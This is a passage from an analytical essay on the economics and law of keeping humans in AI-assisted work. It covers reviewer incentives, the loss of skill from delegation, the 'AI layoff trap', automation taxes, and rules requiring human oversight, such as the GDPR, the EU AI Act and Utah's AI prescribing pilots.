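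Bastani and Cachon's own model gives the same relationship, with payments that rise in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat it as a special case of a more general one. Their reviewer chooses an effort *e*, at a cost *c*(*e*), and catches an AI error with probability *q*(*e*). The finished item is correct with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). A reviewer paid *R* per correct item will increase their effort until the last bit of it earns just what it costs:

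$$R\,p\,q'(e) = c'(e), \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = \frac{c'(e)}{p\,q'(e)}$$

If the AI makes half as many errors, the firm has to pay twice as much for the same effort. Ordinary spot checks don't help, because a firm that verifies and pays for only one item in a hundred has to pay a hundred times as much for each. More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect batch, might slow the growth in cost, but Yin and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on accuracy can stop the cost from growing without limit.

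The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero. A firm that could fine its reviewers would avoid the paradox at little cost. In the second row, it could pay $1.25 an item and charge $1,250 for each missed error. A careful reviewer would lose an average of 25 cents an item in fines and break even. But few people would take a job in which one missed error could cost them a month's rent. Professional pride or fear of dismissal may also lead real reviewers to check, and the models leave out both.

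The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways a firm might respond to the paradox: put off adopting better AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The third has some experimental support. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a field experiment with 181 recruiters, in which those who received lower-quality AI put more effort into reviewing résumés. The effect on effort varies a good deal, though. Showing the fact-checkers the AI's assessments reduced their effort by only about a tenth, too little to cancel the benefit of the information.

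A better remedy is for the firm to plant errors in some of the AI's output and pay the reviewer a bonus for correcting each one. Suppose it plants errors in one item in twenty and pays $25 for each one caught. A reviewer who checks everything then earns an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $25 = $1 an item, which covers the cost of checking however rarely the AI itself errs. The firm also pays about $1 an item instead of $1,250. The planted errors have to look natural, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes. In their simulations of data labelling, planting errors and choosing carefully which items to send to people reduced the budget needed by 70 to 80 per cent. The simulated reviewers responded to bonuses exactly as the theory predicts, but real reviewers may not.

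Planting errors motivates reviewers, but it can't make their checking more valuable. As with the contract reviewers earlier, once the AI's mistakes are rare enough, the firm has no reason to want a reviewer, even a well-motivated one.

### Over-delegation and loss of skill

Some workers will check their AI's output without a bonus for doing so, because they would suffer if a mistake got through. A very small difference in skill can determine whether they check.

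Two workers use an AI that gets 20 per cent of tasks wrong. Doing a task by hand takes an hour, and either worker would get 10 per cent wrong that way. Checking the AI's answer takes ten minutes, and each mistake that isn't caught takes the worker an extra hour to deal with later. One worker catches 85 per cent of the AI's mistakes, so checking saves 0.20 × 0.85 × 60 = 10.2 minutes on average, slightly more than it takes. The other catches 82 per cent and would save only 9.8 minutes, so the second worker doesn't check. Both save time by using the AI, but the first now gets 3 per cent of tasks wrong and the second gets 20 per cent wrong, twice as many as by hand.

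Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove a more general version of this, in which workers also choose how carefully to check. Arbitrarily small differences in checking ability can still lead to sharply different behaviour. The second worker's choice is sensible for them but harms the employer, who loses more from a mistake than the worker does. The result is theoretical, and in a real office the line between the two kinds of worker would presumably be blurred. But it suggests that some people's work can get worse even when AI improves the average, and that teaching people to check faster may do more good than buying a better model.

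People also misjudge how good their AI is. In the model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), whether a more capable AI improves the team's results depends on how these misjudgments affect where workers put their effort.

Over time, people who leave the work to AI forget how to do it. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disengaged, as its designers intended, and gave control to pilots who had little recent practice at flying by hand. They stalled what the historian David Mindell calls "a perfectly good airplane". They could have recovered by lowering the nose, but they didn't, and everyone on board died. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight while the pilot flies. Airlines have found that tail strikes and burst tyres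 are less common when pilots land using these displays than when the plane lands itself.

Better AI may make it harder to keep such skills. In the model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), people learn by diagnosing the AI's failures and lose skill on the cases they leave to it. To keep their skill constant, they have to work on a share of cases equal to

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}$$

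where *π* is how often the AI fails, *φ* is how fast people learn from a failure and *γ* is how fast their skill fades. Suppose *φ* is 20 times *γ*. If the AI fails in 5 per cent of cases, people have to work on half of all cases. If it fails in 0.5 per cent, they have to work on 91 per cent, which would cancel most of the benefit of having the AI.

This depends heavily on the assumption that people learn little from cases the AI gets right. Someone who works through a case without seeing the AI's answer may learn from it whether or not the AI was right. That is a good reason to take the AI away from time to time, as Wharton's Prasanna Tambe suggests, and to train on simulated failures, as pilots do. A firm has to pay for both, and will do so only if it expects to need the skill.

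### Work that may stay human

The radiologists did contribute something the AI could not, because they could use the patient's history. The AI lacked this information for privacy and logistical reasons, which a hospital could overcome by connecting the AI to the records. Such knowledge protects a job only until somebody collects the data. People will keep an advantage longer where the information doesn't exist until someone asks for it, for example when a patient admits to a trusted doctor that they have stopped taking their pills. Even then, some patients may find it easier to tell a machine.

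Cachon thinks the most valuable skill will be knowing when to let AI take a task and when to step in, but the value of this skill looks less secure than he suggests. In the hotel-review experiment, people who were worse than the AI also seemed to be bad at knowing when to trust it. In the fact-checking experiment, nobody had to make that judgment, because a simple rule based on the AI's confidence assigned the cases. A person who is good at dividing the work is most useful where the AI's confidence is a poor guide to how likely it is to be wrong.

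The case for a person adding value is stronger when a decision has no single right answer. Autor and Manyika's examples include caring for a cancer patient and remodelling a kitchen. No test can show that a person should accept six months of severe side effects for a 10 per cent better chance of survival, because that depends on what the person wants from the time they have left. Better AI could describe the options more clearly than any doctor does, and perhaps predict which one the patient would choose, but the choice would still belong to the patient, as the choice of kitchen would to its owner. It is less clear that the oncologist and the architect would still be needed, since they mostly supply expertise, which AI can increasingly supply too.

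A person's position is strongest in what Imas calls the relational sector, where clients want the person as well as the right answer. Chess belongs in this sector because people still pay to watch the world champion play, even though computers have been better for more than twenty years.

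## Can a firm keep people in the work when its rivals do not?

Chess tournaments protect human players by barring computers, but most firms have no such protection from rivals that use AI. A firm can keep a person in the work without falling behind those rivals if

$$v + p + r \ge w - c$$

where *w* is what the firm pays the person for each unit of work and *c* is what AI would cost instead. On the other side, *v* is the value of whatever the person does better than AI, *p* is the extra that customers pay for a human, and *r* is the legal cost, such as fines or damages, that the firm avoids by keeping one.

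Suppose a service sells for $100, of which $30 pays for labour, and AI could do that labour for $3. A rival that automates can charge $73 and make the same profit, so the firm that keeps its staff has to make up the $27 difference. If the staff do the work no better than AI and the law treats both alike, customers have to pay 37 per cent more for the human version. If AI were free, the rival could charge $70, and customers would have to pay 43 per cent more.

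The premium can't go higher than that, because the rival still has to pay for premises, materials and everything else that isn't labour. The ceiling depends on labour's share of the price:

| Labour's share of the price | Most that customers would have to pay for the human version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% more |
| 30% | 43% more |
| 60% | 150% more |

This helps explain why hotels still hire pianists, who add little to the price of a room. The percentage difference in price can rise if suppliers automate too. If the other $70 of costs fell to $35, the human version would cost $65 and the automated one $38, a difference of 71 per cent. But the difference would still be $27, and customers would have more money left to pay it.

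Advantages in speed, scale and quality have no such limit. Even if its staff worked for nothing, the firm could charge only $3 less than the automated rival. That won't win back many customers if the rival delivers in a minute what takes people a week, or makes far fewer mistakes. In the formula, *v* is then negative, with no lower limit. *p* can be negative too, as it seems to be for taxi passengers who pay extra to ride without a driver. A firm that keeps people in the work is therefore safest when its rivals' only advantage is cost.

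A firm can also keep only part of the work human. Suppose having people do the whole job adds $20 in better decisions and customer goodwill but costs $27 more than using AI. If people can provide $15 of that value in a third of the hours, keeping them for those hours costs only $9 more ($10 in wages minus $1 saved on AI), and the firm comes out $6 ahead. Competition may therefore shrink the human part of a job long before eliminating it, as happened when Klarna kept a few people for customers who asked for a person.

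### The customers a firm lays off

The break-even condition assumes that a firm's sales don't depend on how many people have jobs. That is nearly true for one firm and false for all firms together, because workers are also customers. Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas build a model on this difference in *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026). *N* identical firms sell to the same market, and each decides what share of its tasks, *α*, to give to AI:

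1. Giving a task to AI saves the firm *s*, the wage minus the cost of AI.
2. The worker who loses the task recovers only part of the wage, through a new job or benefits, and so spends less. Spending on the *N* firms' products falls by *ℓ*.
3. The firms share the market equally, so the firm that automated loses *ℓ*/*N* in sales. Its rivals lose the rest.
4. Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Fitting AI to the next task costs *kα*, which rises as the firm automates more.

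Each firm goes on automating until the saving on the next task, less its own share of the lost sales, equals the cost of fitting AI to it. If the firms decided together, they would count all of the lost sales:

$$\alpha_{\text{competing}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k} \qquad\qquad \alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s - \ell}{k}$$

Take the wage as the unit of money, and let *s* be 0.7, *ℓ* 0.35 and *k* 1. These values would hold if AI cost 30 per cent of the wage, displaced workers recovered 30 per cent of their pay and workers spent half their income on these firms' products. The rate that maximises joint profit is then 35 per cent, however many firms there are, but only a single firm would choose it:

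| Number of firms | Share of tasks each automates | Change in each firm's profit, as a share of its original wage bill | Change in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +6.1% | −25% |
| 2 | 52.5% | +4.6% | −37% |
| 5 | 63% | +2.2% | −44% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | −49% |

In the last row, firms automate 70 per cent of their tasks and earn no more than if none of them had automated anything, while workers lose half their income. If displaced workers recovered even less of their pay, the firms' owners would lose as well.

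No firm can escape this by holding back. Suppose there are two firms, each with a wage bill of $1 million, and each can automate either 35 or 52.5 per cent of its tasks. Their profits rise by:

| | Rival automates 35% | Rival automates 52.5% |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm automates 35%** | Firm $61,000, rival $61,000 | Firm $31,000, rival $77,000 |
| **Firm automates 52.5%** | Firm $77,000, rival $31,000 | Firm $46,000, rival $46,000 |

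The firm makes about $15,000 more by choosing the higher rate, whatever its rival does. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy, and this game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the game of chicken between Acemoglu's bargaining agents, by contrast, a firm should back down if it knows that the other side won't. Two executives who had both read the paper would still choose 52.5 per cent, because understanding the dilemma doesn't change which rate makes each firm more money.

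Rival firms could agree to limit automation, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, and none could easily see how much of the others' work AI was doing. An agreement would also be weaker if it left any firm out. If four of five firms kept to a pact that maximised their combined profit, they would automate 42 per cent of their tasks, while the fifth would automate 63 per cent. Competition authorities might also object to rivals agreeing on how to run their businesses in order to raise profits.

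Better AI makes the problem worse. If AI produces more per task than a person, each firm has a second reason to automate, which is to take customers from its rivals. But when all firms automate, none gains market share. Falk and Tsoukalas add that better AI does not necessarily make society poorer, because prices also fall.

### Taxing automation

Since each firm ignores the sales that its rivals lose, Falk and Tsoukalas propose charging it for them. The tax on each automated task would be

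$$\tau = \ell\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

which is 28 per cent of the wage when there are five firms. Their formulas also give the effect of some other policies in the same example:

| Policy, with five firms | Share of tasks firms automate | Share that would maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 63% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 61% | 35% |
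| Retraining, so that displaced workers recover 65% of their pay instead of 30% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Automation tax of 28% of the wage | 35% | 35% |

A tax on profits does not change how much a firm automates, because a firm that keeps, say, 75 per cent of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. Retraining halves the gap between the actual and desirable rates of automation, but it does so by raising the desirable rate. If displaced workers recovered all of their pay, the gap would vanish, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The case for taxing automation therefore depends on how much of their pay displaced workers recover.

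An automation tax would not keep people in every job, even if it worked perfectly. In the $100 service, a tax of 28 per cent of the wage would add $8.40 to the automated price, and the human version would still cost 23 per cent more. The tax is meant to stop automation that saves the firm little, but in this example AI saves 90 per cent of the labour cost.

The same is true of the tax that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated. According to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), they put the best rate at 10.15 per cent, so that firms would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that. They estimate that this would raise employment by 1.14 per cent. The tax would discourage what they call "so-so automation", which replaces workers without making production much cheaper. As AI gets cheaper, less automation will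 fit that description.

A government also has to be able to measure what it taxes. Tax officials can't easily tell which tasks a firm has automated, although Falk and Tsoukalas think that payroll and purchasing records could give a good estimate. Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, suggests taxing tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies usually bill their customers. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, he proposes starting with a low rate and raising it gradually. He would also perhaps give employers a tax credit for training a worker, and they could use a third of it in each year that the worker remained employed.

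A token tax is easier to collect but poorly targeted. Like a tax on computing power, it falls on assistants as well as agents, and it shrinks as AI gets cheaper. A 100 per cent tax on the $3 of AI in the $100 service would raise the automated price only to $76. Matching the price of the human version would require a 900 per cent tax. Rajan wants the tax mainly to offset the payroll contributions that firms make for workers but not for AI, and a modest rate might be enough for that.

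### Does the trap exist outside the model?

In the model, either a person or AI does each task, and in the basic version they do it equally well. One extension lets AI produce more than a person, but none lets the two produce more together than either would alone, so the model can't show whether they would. Falk and Tsoukalas discuss informally what would happen if human and automated tasks depended on each other, as in the O-ring model. They expect that firms would automate less, but still too much.

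The model also has only one sector, and Falk and Tsoukalas argue that this understates the problem because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. That is right for the economy as a whole, but it also means that a typical industry has little to gain from restraint. If accountants spent 2 per cent of their income on accountancy instead of half, and the other figures stayed the same, five accountancy firms would automate 69.7 per cent of their tasks, when 68.6 per cent would maximise their joint profit. That difference of about one percentage point is too small to lead firms to organise a pact or break one.

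So the trap matters mainly for the whole economy, where there are millions of firms and each industry loses sales because of layoffs in all the others. At that scale, other forces that the model omits become important. A central bank would probably cut interest rates if spending fell. Owners would also spend some of their extra profit, whereas in the basic model they spend none of it on the firms' products. In an extension where they spend half of it on those products, the five firms in the original example automate 58 per cent of their tasks instead of 63.

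Prices may matter more. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht responds to an essay about a spiral of layoffs and falling demand by arguing that prices are a "natural brake" on any such spiral. When AI makes goods plentiful, they get cheaper and people buy more of them. Prices also fall in Falk and Tsoukalas's model, but customers never spend more in response, so cheaper goods can't bring in more revenue. In many real markets, lower prices would raise revenue. Rajan expects lower prices to increase sales and thinks this should create jobs. But as with the aircraft inspections, more sales save jobs only if they grow as fast as output per worker.

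In an article for the newsletter Forward Future, Scott Santens, who campaigns for a universal basic income, accepts that the trap is real but objects that Falk and Tsoukalas assumed their conclusion about basic income. They treat it as a fixed sum that everyone receives, employed or not, and such a sum can't affect a firm's decision to lay off one more person. Santens argues that a basic income would also let people retrain or wait for a good job, and so recover more of their lost pay.

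The objection is partly fair, and Falk and Tsoukalas say that their result is not a judgment on every kind of basic income. But a basic income could also have the opposite effect. In the survey by Jacobs, most workers said they would leave their job if they were guaranteed their current salary, and people who stop working recover none of their wage. Santens's evidence from Alaska, where residents have received an annual dividend since 1982, doesn't settle the question, because the economists who studied the dividend found no effect on overall employment.

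Santens also points out that the model treats human-made and AI-made products as identical, although people with a secure income might pay more for human work, which would restore the premium *p* in the break-even condition. If customers paid an extra 20 per cent of the wage for each task a person did, and cut their spending elsewhere to afford it, the five firms would automate 43 per cent of their tasks instead of 63. But the rate that maximised joint profit would also fall, from 35 to 15 per cent, so the firms would still have an incentive to automate too much.

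The most important unknown is how much of their income displaced workers recover. Falk and Tsoukalas cite research showing that workers who lost their jobs in earlier upheavals suffered large and lasting losses. The evidence so far suggests that losses from AI are smaller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers aged 35 and over are taking about five weeks longer to find a job. Losing five weeks' pay costs them about a tenth of a year's income, which is painful but much less than the 70 per cent loss in the example. Lower pay in the next job would do more damage because it can last for years.

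It is also unclear how many people AI has displaced. Falk and Tsoukalas cite news reports that Salesforce and Block each cut about 4,000 jobs. But company announcements are poor evidence of AI's effect on employment, as FAI's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) argues, partly because an executive may blame AI rather than admit to having hired too many people. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory of Anthropic had found no rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, compared with less exposed workers. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement has not reached the scale their model describes, and present the trap as a weakness in the economy rather than a current crisis.

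### Workers who cannot borrow

Firms might automate too fast even if their sales never suffered. In *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024), the problem is that displaced workers need money soon and can't borrow it. Retraining or finding a new occupation takes time, so their income falls sharply and then partly recovers. Someone with good credit could borrow against the recovery, but a person who has just lost their job usually can't.

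Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent. A firm will spend $100 on automation this year to gain $106 next year. A displaced worker who is behind on the rent would not give up $100 now for $106 next year, and perhaps not even for $130. The firm decides when to automate, and it uses the market interest rate, which doesn't reflect how badly the worker needs the money now. Automating more slowly would leave displaced workers with more income when they need it most, and they would willingly accept lower economic output later in exchange.

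Beraja and Zorzi fitted a detailed version of this model to the American economy, including the way wages in different occupations have changed since 1980. The tax on automation that they recommend would start at about 5 per cent, rise to 7 per cent over a decade and then fall to roughly zero by the 25th year. It would lengthen the time in which half of the automation takes place from 16 years to 22. They measure the effects on welfare as equivalent changes in consumption:

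| Group | Change in welfare |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Workers in other occupations | −0.19% |
| New generations | −0.08% |
| Society overall | +0.20% |

These gains are small, though the earlier working paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), put the overall gain at 4 per cent, twenty times as much. A government could also help displaced workers directly, but to match the tax's benefit to them, it would have to give each an average of about $20,000. Beraja and Zorzi say this would cost far more than the United States now spends on workers displaced by trade.

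Their argument avoids most of the objections to Falk and Tsoukalas because it doesn't depend on a collapse in demand or on assumptions about how owners spend their profits. But it gives firms no reason to slow automation, even collectively, because the benefit goes to workers. It also justifies only a delay. The pace of automation since 1980 may also be a poor guide to the pace of AI. If AI displaced people much faster, more of them would be unable to borrow at the same time, and the case for slowing down would probably be stronger.

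### Do firms that automate gain on their rivals?

Most firms that keep people in the work today are still competing with others that do the same. Rajan cites a May 2026 US Census Bureau survey in which 20 per cent of firms with fewer than 20 employees used AI in any business function, compared with 37 per cent of those with at least 250. Rajan says that many large companies are still running trials and putting off decisions about staff, and that competition will eventually force them to adopt AI more fully.

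Falk and Tsoukalas's model of the layoff trap predicts the most excessive automation in industries divided among many competitors, which often consist of small firms. The figures don't match this prediction well, because small firms have so far used AI less. They may find it harder to fit AI into their work, while the model assumes this is equally costly for every firm. That difference could disappear quickly as AI products get easier to use.

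Where firms have used AI heavily, the results look more like what the pessimists expect. In a few such American industries, output per worker is rising fast while employment falls, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). But industry-wide figures can't show whether the firms that automated most took business from the others. AI also may not be the only cause of the fall in employment. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, calls the timing of the apparent effect on jobs surprising because it began in 2022, when AI models could do very little.

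The best time to study whether automation gives firms a competitive advantage is when some firms in an industry have automated and others have not. If every firm automates to keep up, none gains on the others, and a researcher might conclude that automation brings no advantage, even though a firm that refused would have lost customers.

In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo studied 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 adopted industrial robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters became more productive and hired more people, but their competitors lost jobs, and overall employment tended to fall. This is the pattern to expect if firms that keep people in the work lose ground to those that automate. However, the adopters were larger to begin with and may have been better run, so robots may not explain all of their success. The findings also may not apply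 to AI agents in offices, which differ from robots on a production line.

Waymo's growth in San Francisco, which came without lower prices, suggests the same thing. But its parent company could afford to spend heavily for years before the service attracted many passengers, so Waymo's market share doesn't show that driverless taxis are more profitable than taxis with drivers.

Falk and Tsoukalas suggest watching profits too. A technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, so if an industry laid off many people and its profits fell, the layoff trap would be a plausible explanation. They recommend looking in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where firms are already replacing staff. The test would need to separate lost demand from ordinary price competition, which can pass all the savings on to customers.

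The pressure may also come suddenly. Goldman Sachs research described by Human Resources Director suggests that wider job losses tend to come only in a recession. A profitable firm can keep people whose work no longer meets the break-even condition, because its owners can accept a lower return. When sales fall, it may have to let them go to survive.

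## Can governments and professions keep a human role required?

A rule that binds every competitor removes the pressure to automate before the others do. If the law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, a clinic that pays doctors to do this won't lose patients to a competitor that has automated the job. Europe, China and several American states already have rules that require or protect human work, and some unions have won similar terms in their contracts. But many of these rules require less human involvement than they seem to, and none binds competitors everywhere.

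### A person in the decision

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has limited automated decisions since 2018. Under Article 22, a company may not let a machine alone make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, allowed by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person challenge the decision and have a human review it. National data protection authorities can fine companies up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people can also sue.

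Courts have refused to accept token human involvement. In 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal heard the case of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Schufa, a German agency that calculates credit scores. It held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even when the lender makes the final choice.

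Legislators have been less strict. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, passed an act in 2025 that allows most automated decisions as long as people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. Both changes shift people from making decisions to hearing appeals, which takes far fewer staff.

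The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess borrowers. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that a person can understand their output, override it and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act does not generally require a person to decide each case. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other uses, an overseer who watches the system and can stop it might satisfy the Act.

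The oversight duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but that May the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The EU did so partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the delay did not change the duty itself. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only gave itself more time.

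Once the duty applies, national regulators will be able to fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. Suppose it saves €3 million a year by letting its overseers approve everything unread, and regulators have a 5 per cent chance each year of catching it. The expected fine is then at most €1.5 million a year, half of what the company saves. The expected fine would match the savings only if the chance of being caught rose to 10 per cent and the regulator imposed the maximum. Inspectors can easily check that a company employs overseers, but they will find it much harder to tell whether those overseers think before they approve.

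### Jobs that the law reserves for people

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists there may use AI for paperwork and, if the client consents, to record sessions, but AI may not counsel clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. The state's professional licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law led the company behind a therapy chatbot called Ash to stop offering it in the state. But the ban applies to services that offer therapy, so people in Illinois can still discuss their depression with a general-purpose chatbot without regulators knowing.

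Attempts to keep drivers in trucks have been less successful. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in every heavy self-driving truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The state's motor vehicle department already banned such trucks from public roads, but in 2025 it proposed rules that would allow them. Texas has no such ban, and that spring the company Aurora began driving freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody on board. Within weeks, it put a person back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for one. Aurora said the person would only observe, not drive.

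Federal action could also undo state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Protecting the worker and not the role

Chinese law protects some employees from dismissal when AI replaces them, but it does not require employers to keep a human in the job. An employer may dismiss a worker if a "major change in objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published a case about a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer switched to AI and dismissed him. The arbitrators ruled that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not a change in circumstances, so the dismissal was unlawful. In 2026, a court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion about the dismissal of a quality supervisor who had refused to move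 to another post at 40 per cent less pay.

These rulings make it more expensive to replace people, but they don't rule it out. An employer who dismisses a worker unlawfully generally owes two months' pay for each year of service, which is twice the normal severance. For a worker with ten years' service who earns 25,000 yuan a month, that is 500,000 yuan. If AI does the job for 5,000 yuan a month, the employer recovers the money in 25 months. The worker can ask for the job back instead of the money, but employers can avoid dismissals altogether by waiting for people to retire and hiring nobody in their place. Chinese judges are also not bound by each other's rulings in the way American judges are. Meanwhile, the government is urging industry to adopt AI agents quickly.

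### What unions have written into contracts

The strongest guarantees for American workers are in a dockworkers' contract. The International Longshoremen's Association represents workers at ports from Maine to Texas, and its contract bars fully automated terminals and equipment until September 2030. Employers may introduce partly automated cranes if they agree with the union on how to staff them. The union can take violations to arbitration, and employers were reminded by a three-day strike in October 2024 how much a longer one would cost them. The ban has held so far. West Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, which accepted automation years ago in return for money and job guarantees, and Los Angeles and Long Beach now have automated terminals.

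The East Coast union has unusual advantages. It bargains with a single group of employers, a port can't move abroad, and anyone can see whether a crane has an operator.

Hollywood's unions have a harder job keeping a human role required. Under the contract that screenwriters won in 2023, studios could not credit AI as a writer or make writers use it, and they had to tell writers when material given to them came from AI. A separate clause required most series to employ at least three writers. The actors' contract of the same year required consent and payment for digital copies of performers. Studios could still use entirely synthetic performers, but they had to notify the union and bargain over it. Both unions can take a breach to arbitration, but they have to discover it first, and nobody can tell from a script whether a producer's notes came from a chatbot. The contracts also bound only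 the companies that had signed them, and both expired in mid-2026, so the unions had to bargain over AI again within three years.

### How a requirement loosened in Utah

A state can also relax a requirement without repealing it. Utah reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but in 2024 its legislature created an office that can adjust how a rule applies to a particular AI product. The office needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry, and the change lasts for a limited, supervised period, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In October 2026 the state used this power to let an AI made by Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne, in an app that costs from $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports. The doctor's part shrinks in three stages:

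| Patients | What the doctor does | What the doctor can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Any mistake the doctor notices |
| 500 in the second stage | Reviews decisions daily, after the AI has issued the prescription | Further harm from a mistake |
| After that | Reviews a sample once a week | Similar mistakes in future |

Only the first stage has a human in the loop, because after that nobody has to approve a prescription before it takes effect. By Karnofsky's descriptions, Nolla would be a tool for its first hundred patients and an agent from then on, without any change to the software.

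How much can the state learn before each step? If doctors check *n* prescriptions and find no serious mistakes, the highest error rate *p* that remains plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred prescriptions without an error are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 3 per cent, and 500 with one of up to 0.6 per cent. That may be good enough evidence for acne creams, but it would be weak evidence for a drug that can kill. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the system can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and does not treat severe acne.

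An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets AI renew prescriptions for a wider range of drugs. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and about a tenth after that, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If five of 5,000 later renewals contain a serious mistake, doctors who check a random tenth have only a 41 per cent chance of seeing any of them (1 − 0.9⁵).

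Utah's medical board raised concerns about that pilot. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the legislature had authorised temporary waivers so the state could test AI safely in a controlled environment. Six months later the state moved from allowing renewals to allowing first prescriptions, though Nolla worked with the board before its launch. A profession can therefore lose control of a rule about its own work if the legislature gives someone else the power to waive it.

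There is a good argument for loosening the rule. About one in three Americans live in places with too little health care, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. Requiring a doctor doesn't help patients who can't get to one. Nolla also says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations. Disagreement in the other cases doesn't prove the AI was wrong, since doctors also disagree with each other.

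The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Unless Utah renews it or changes the law, doctors will then have to write these prescriptions again. Federal law might end it sooner. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

### Weapons that don't wait for permission

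Utah can take its time studying its results because no other state can harm it by letting AI prescribe first, but an army could be harmed by a rival that adopts autonomous weapons first. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two more years drawing up rules for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person, but left open whether the rules would be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks took place under a convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus, so any of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer,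 said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Brazil was one of seven countries that had proposed full negotiations.

Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for starting it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is due to begin work in late 2027, a year before the diplomats' deadline for proposing rules.

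A new command does not by itself remove people from decisions to kill, since people fly many drones remotely. The Pentagon's policy, last updated in 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

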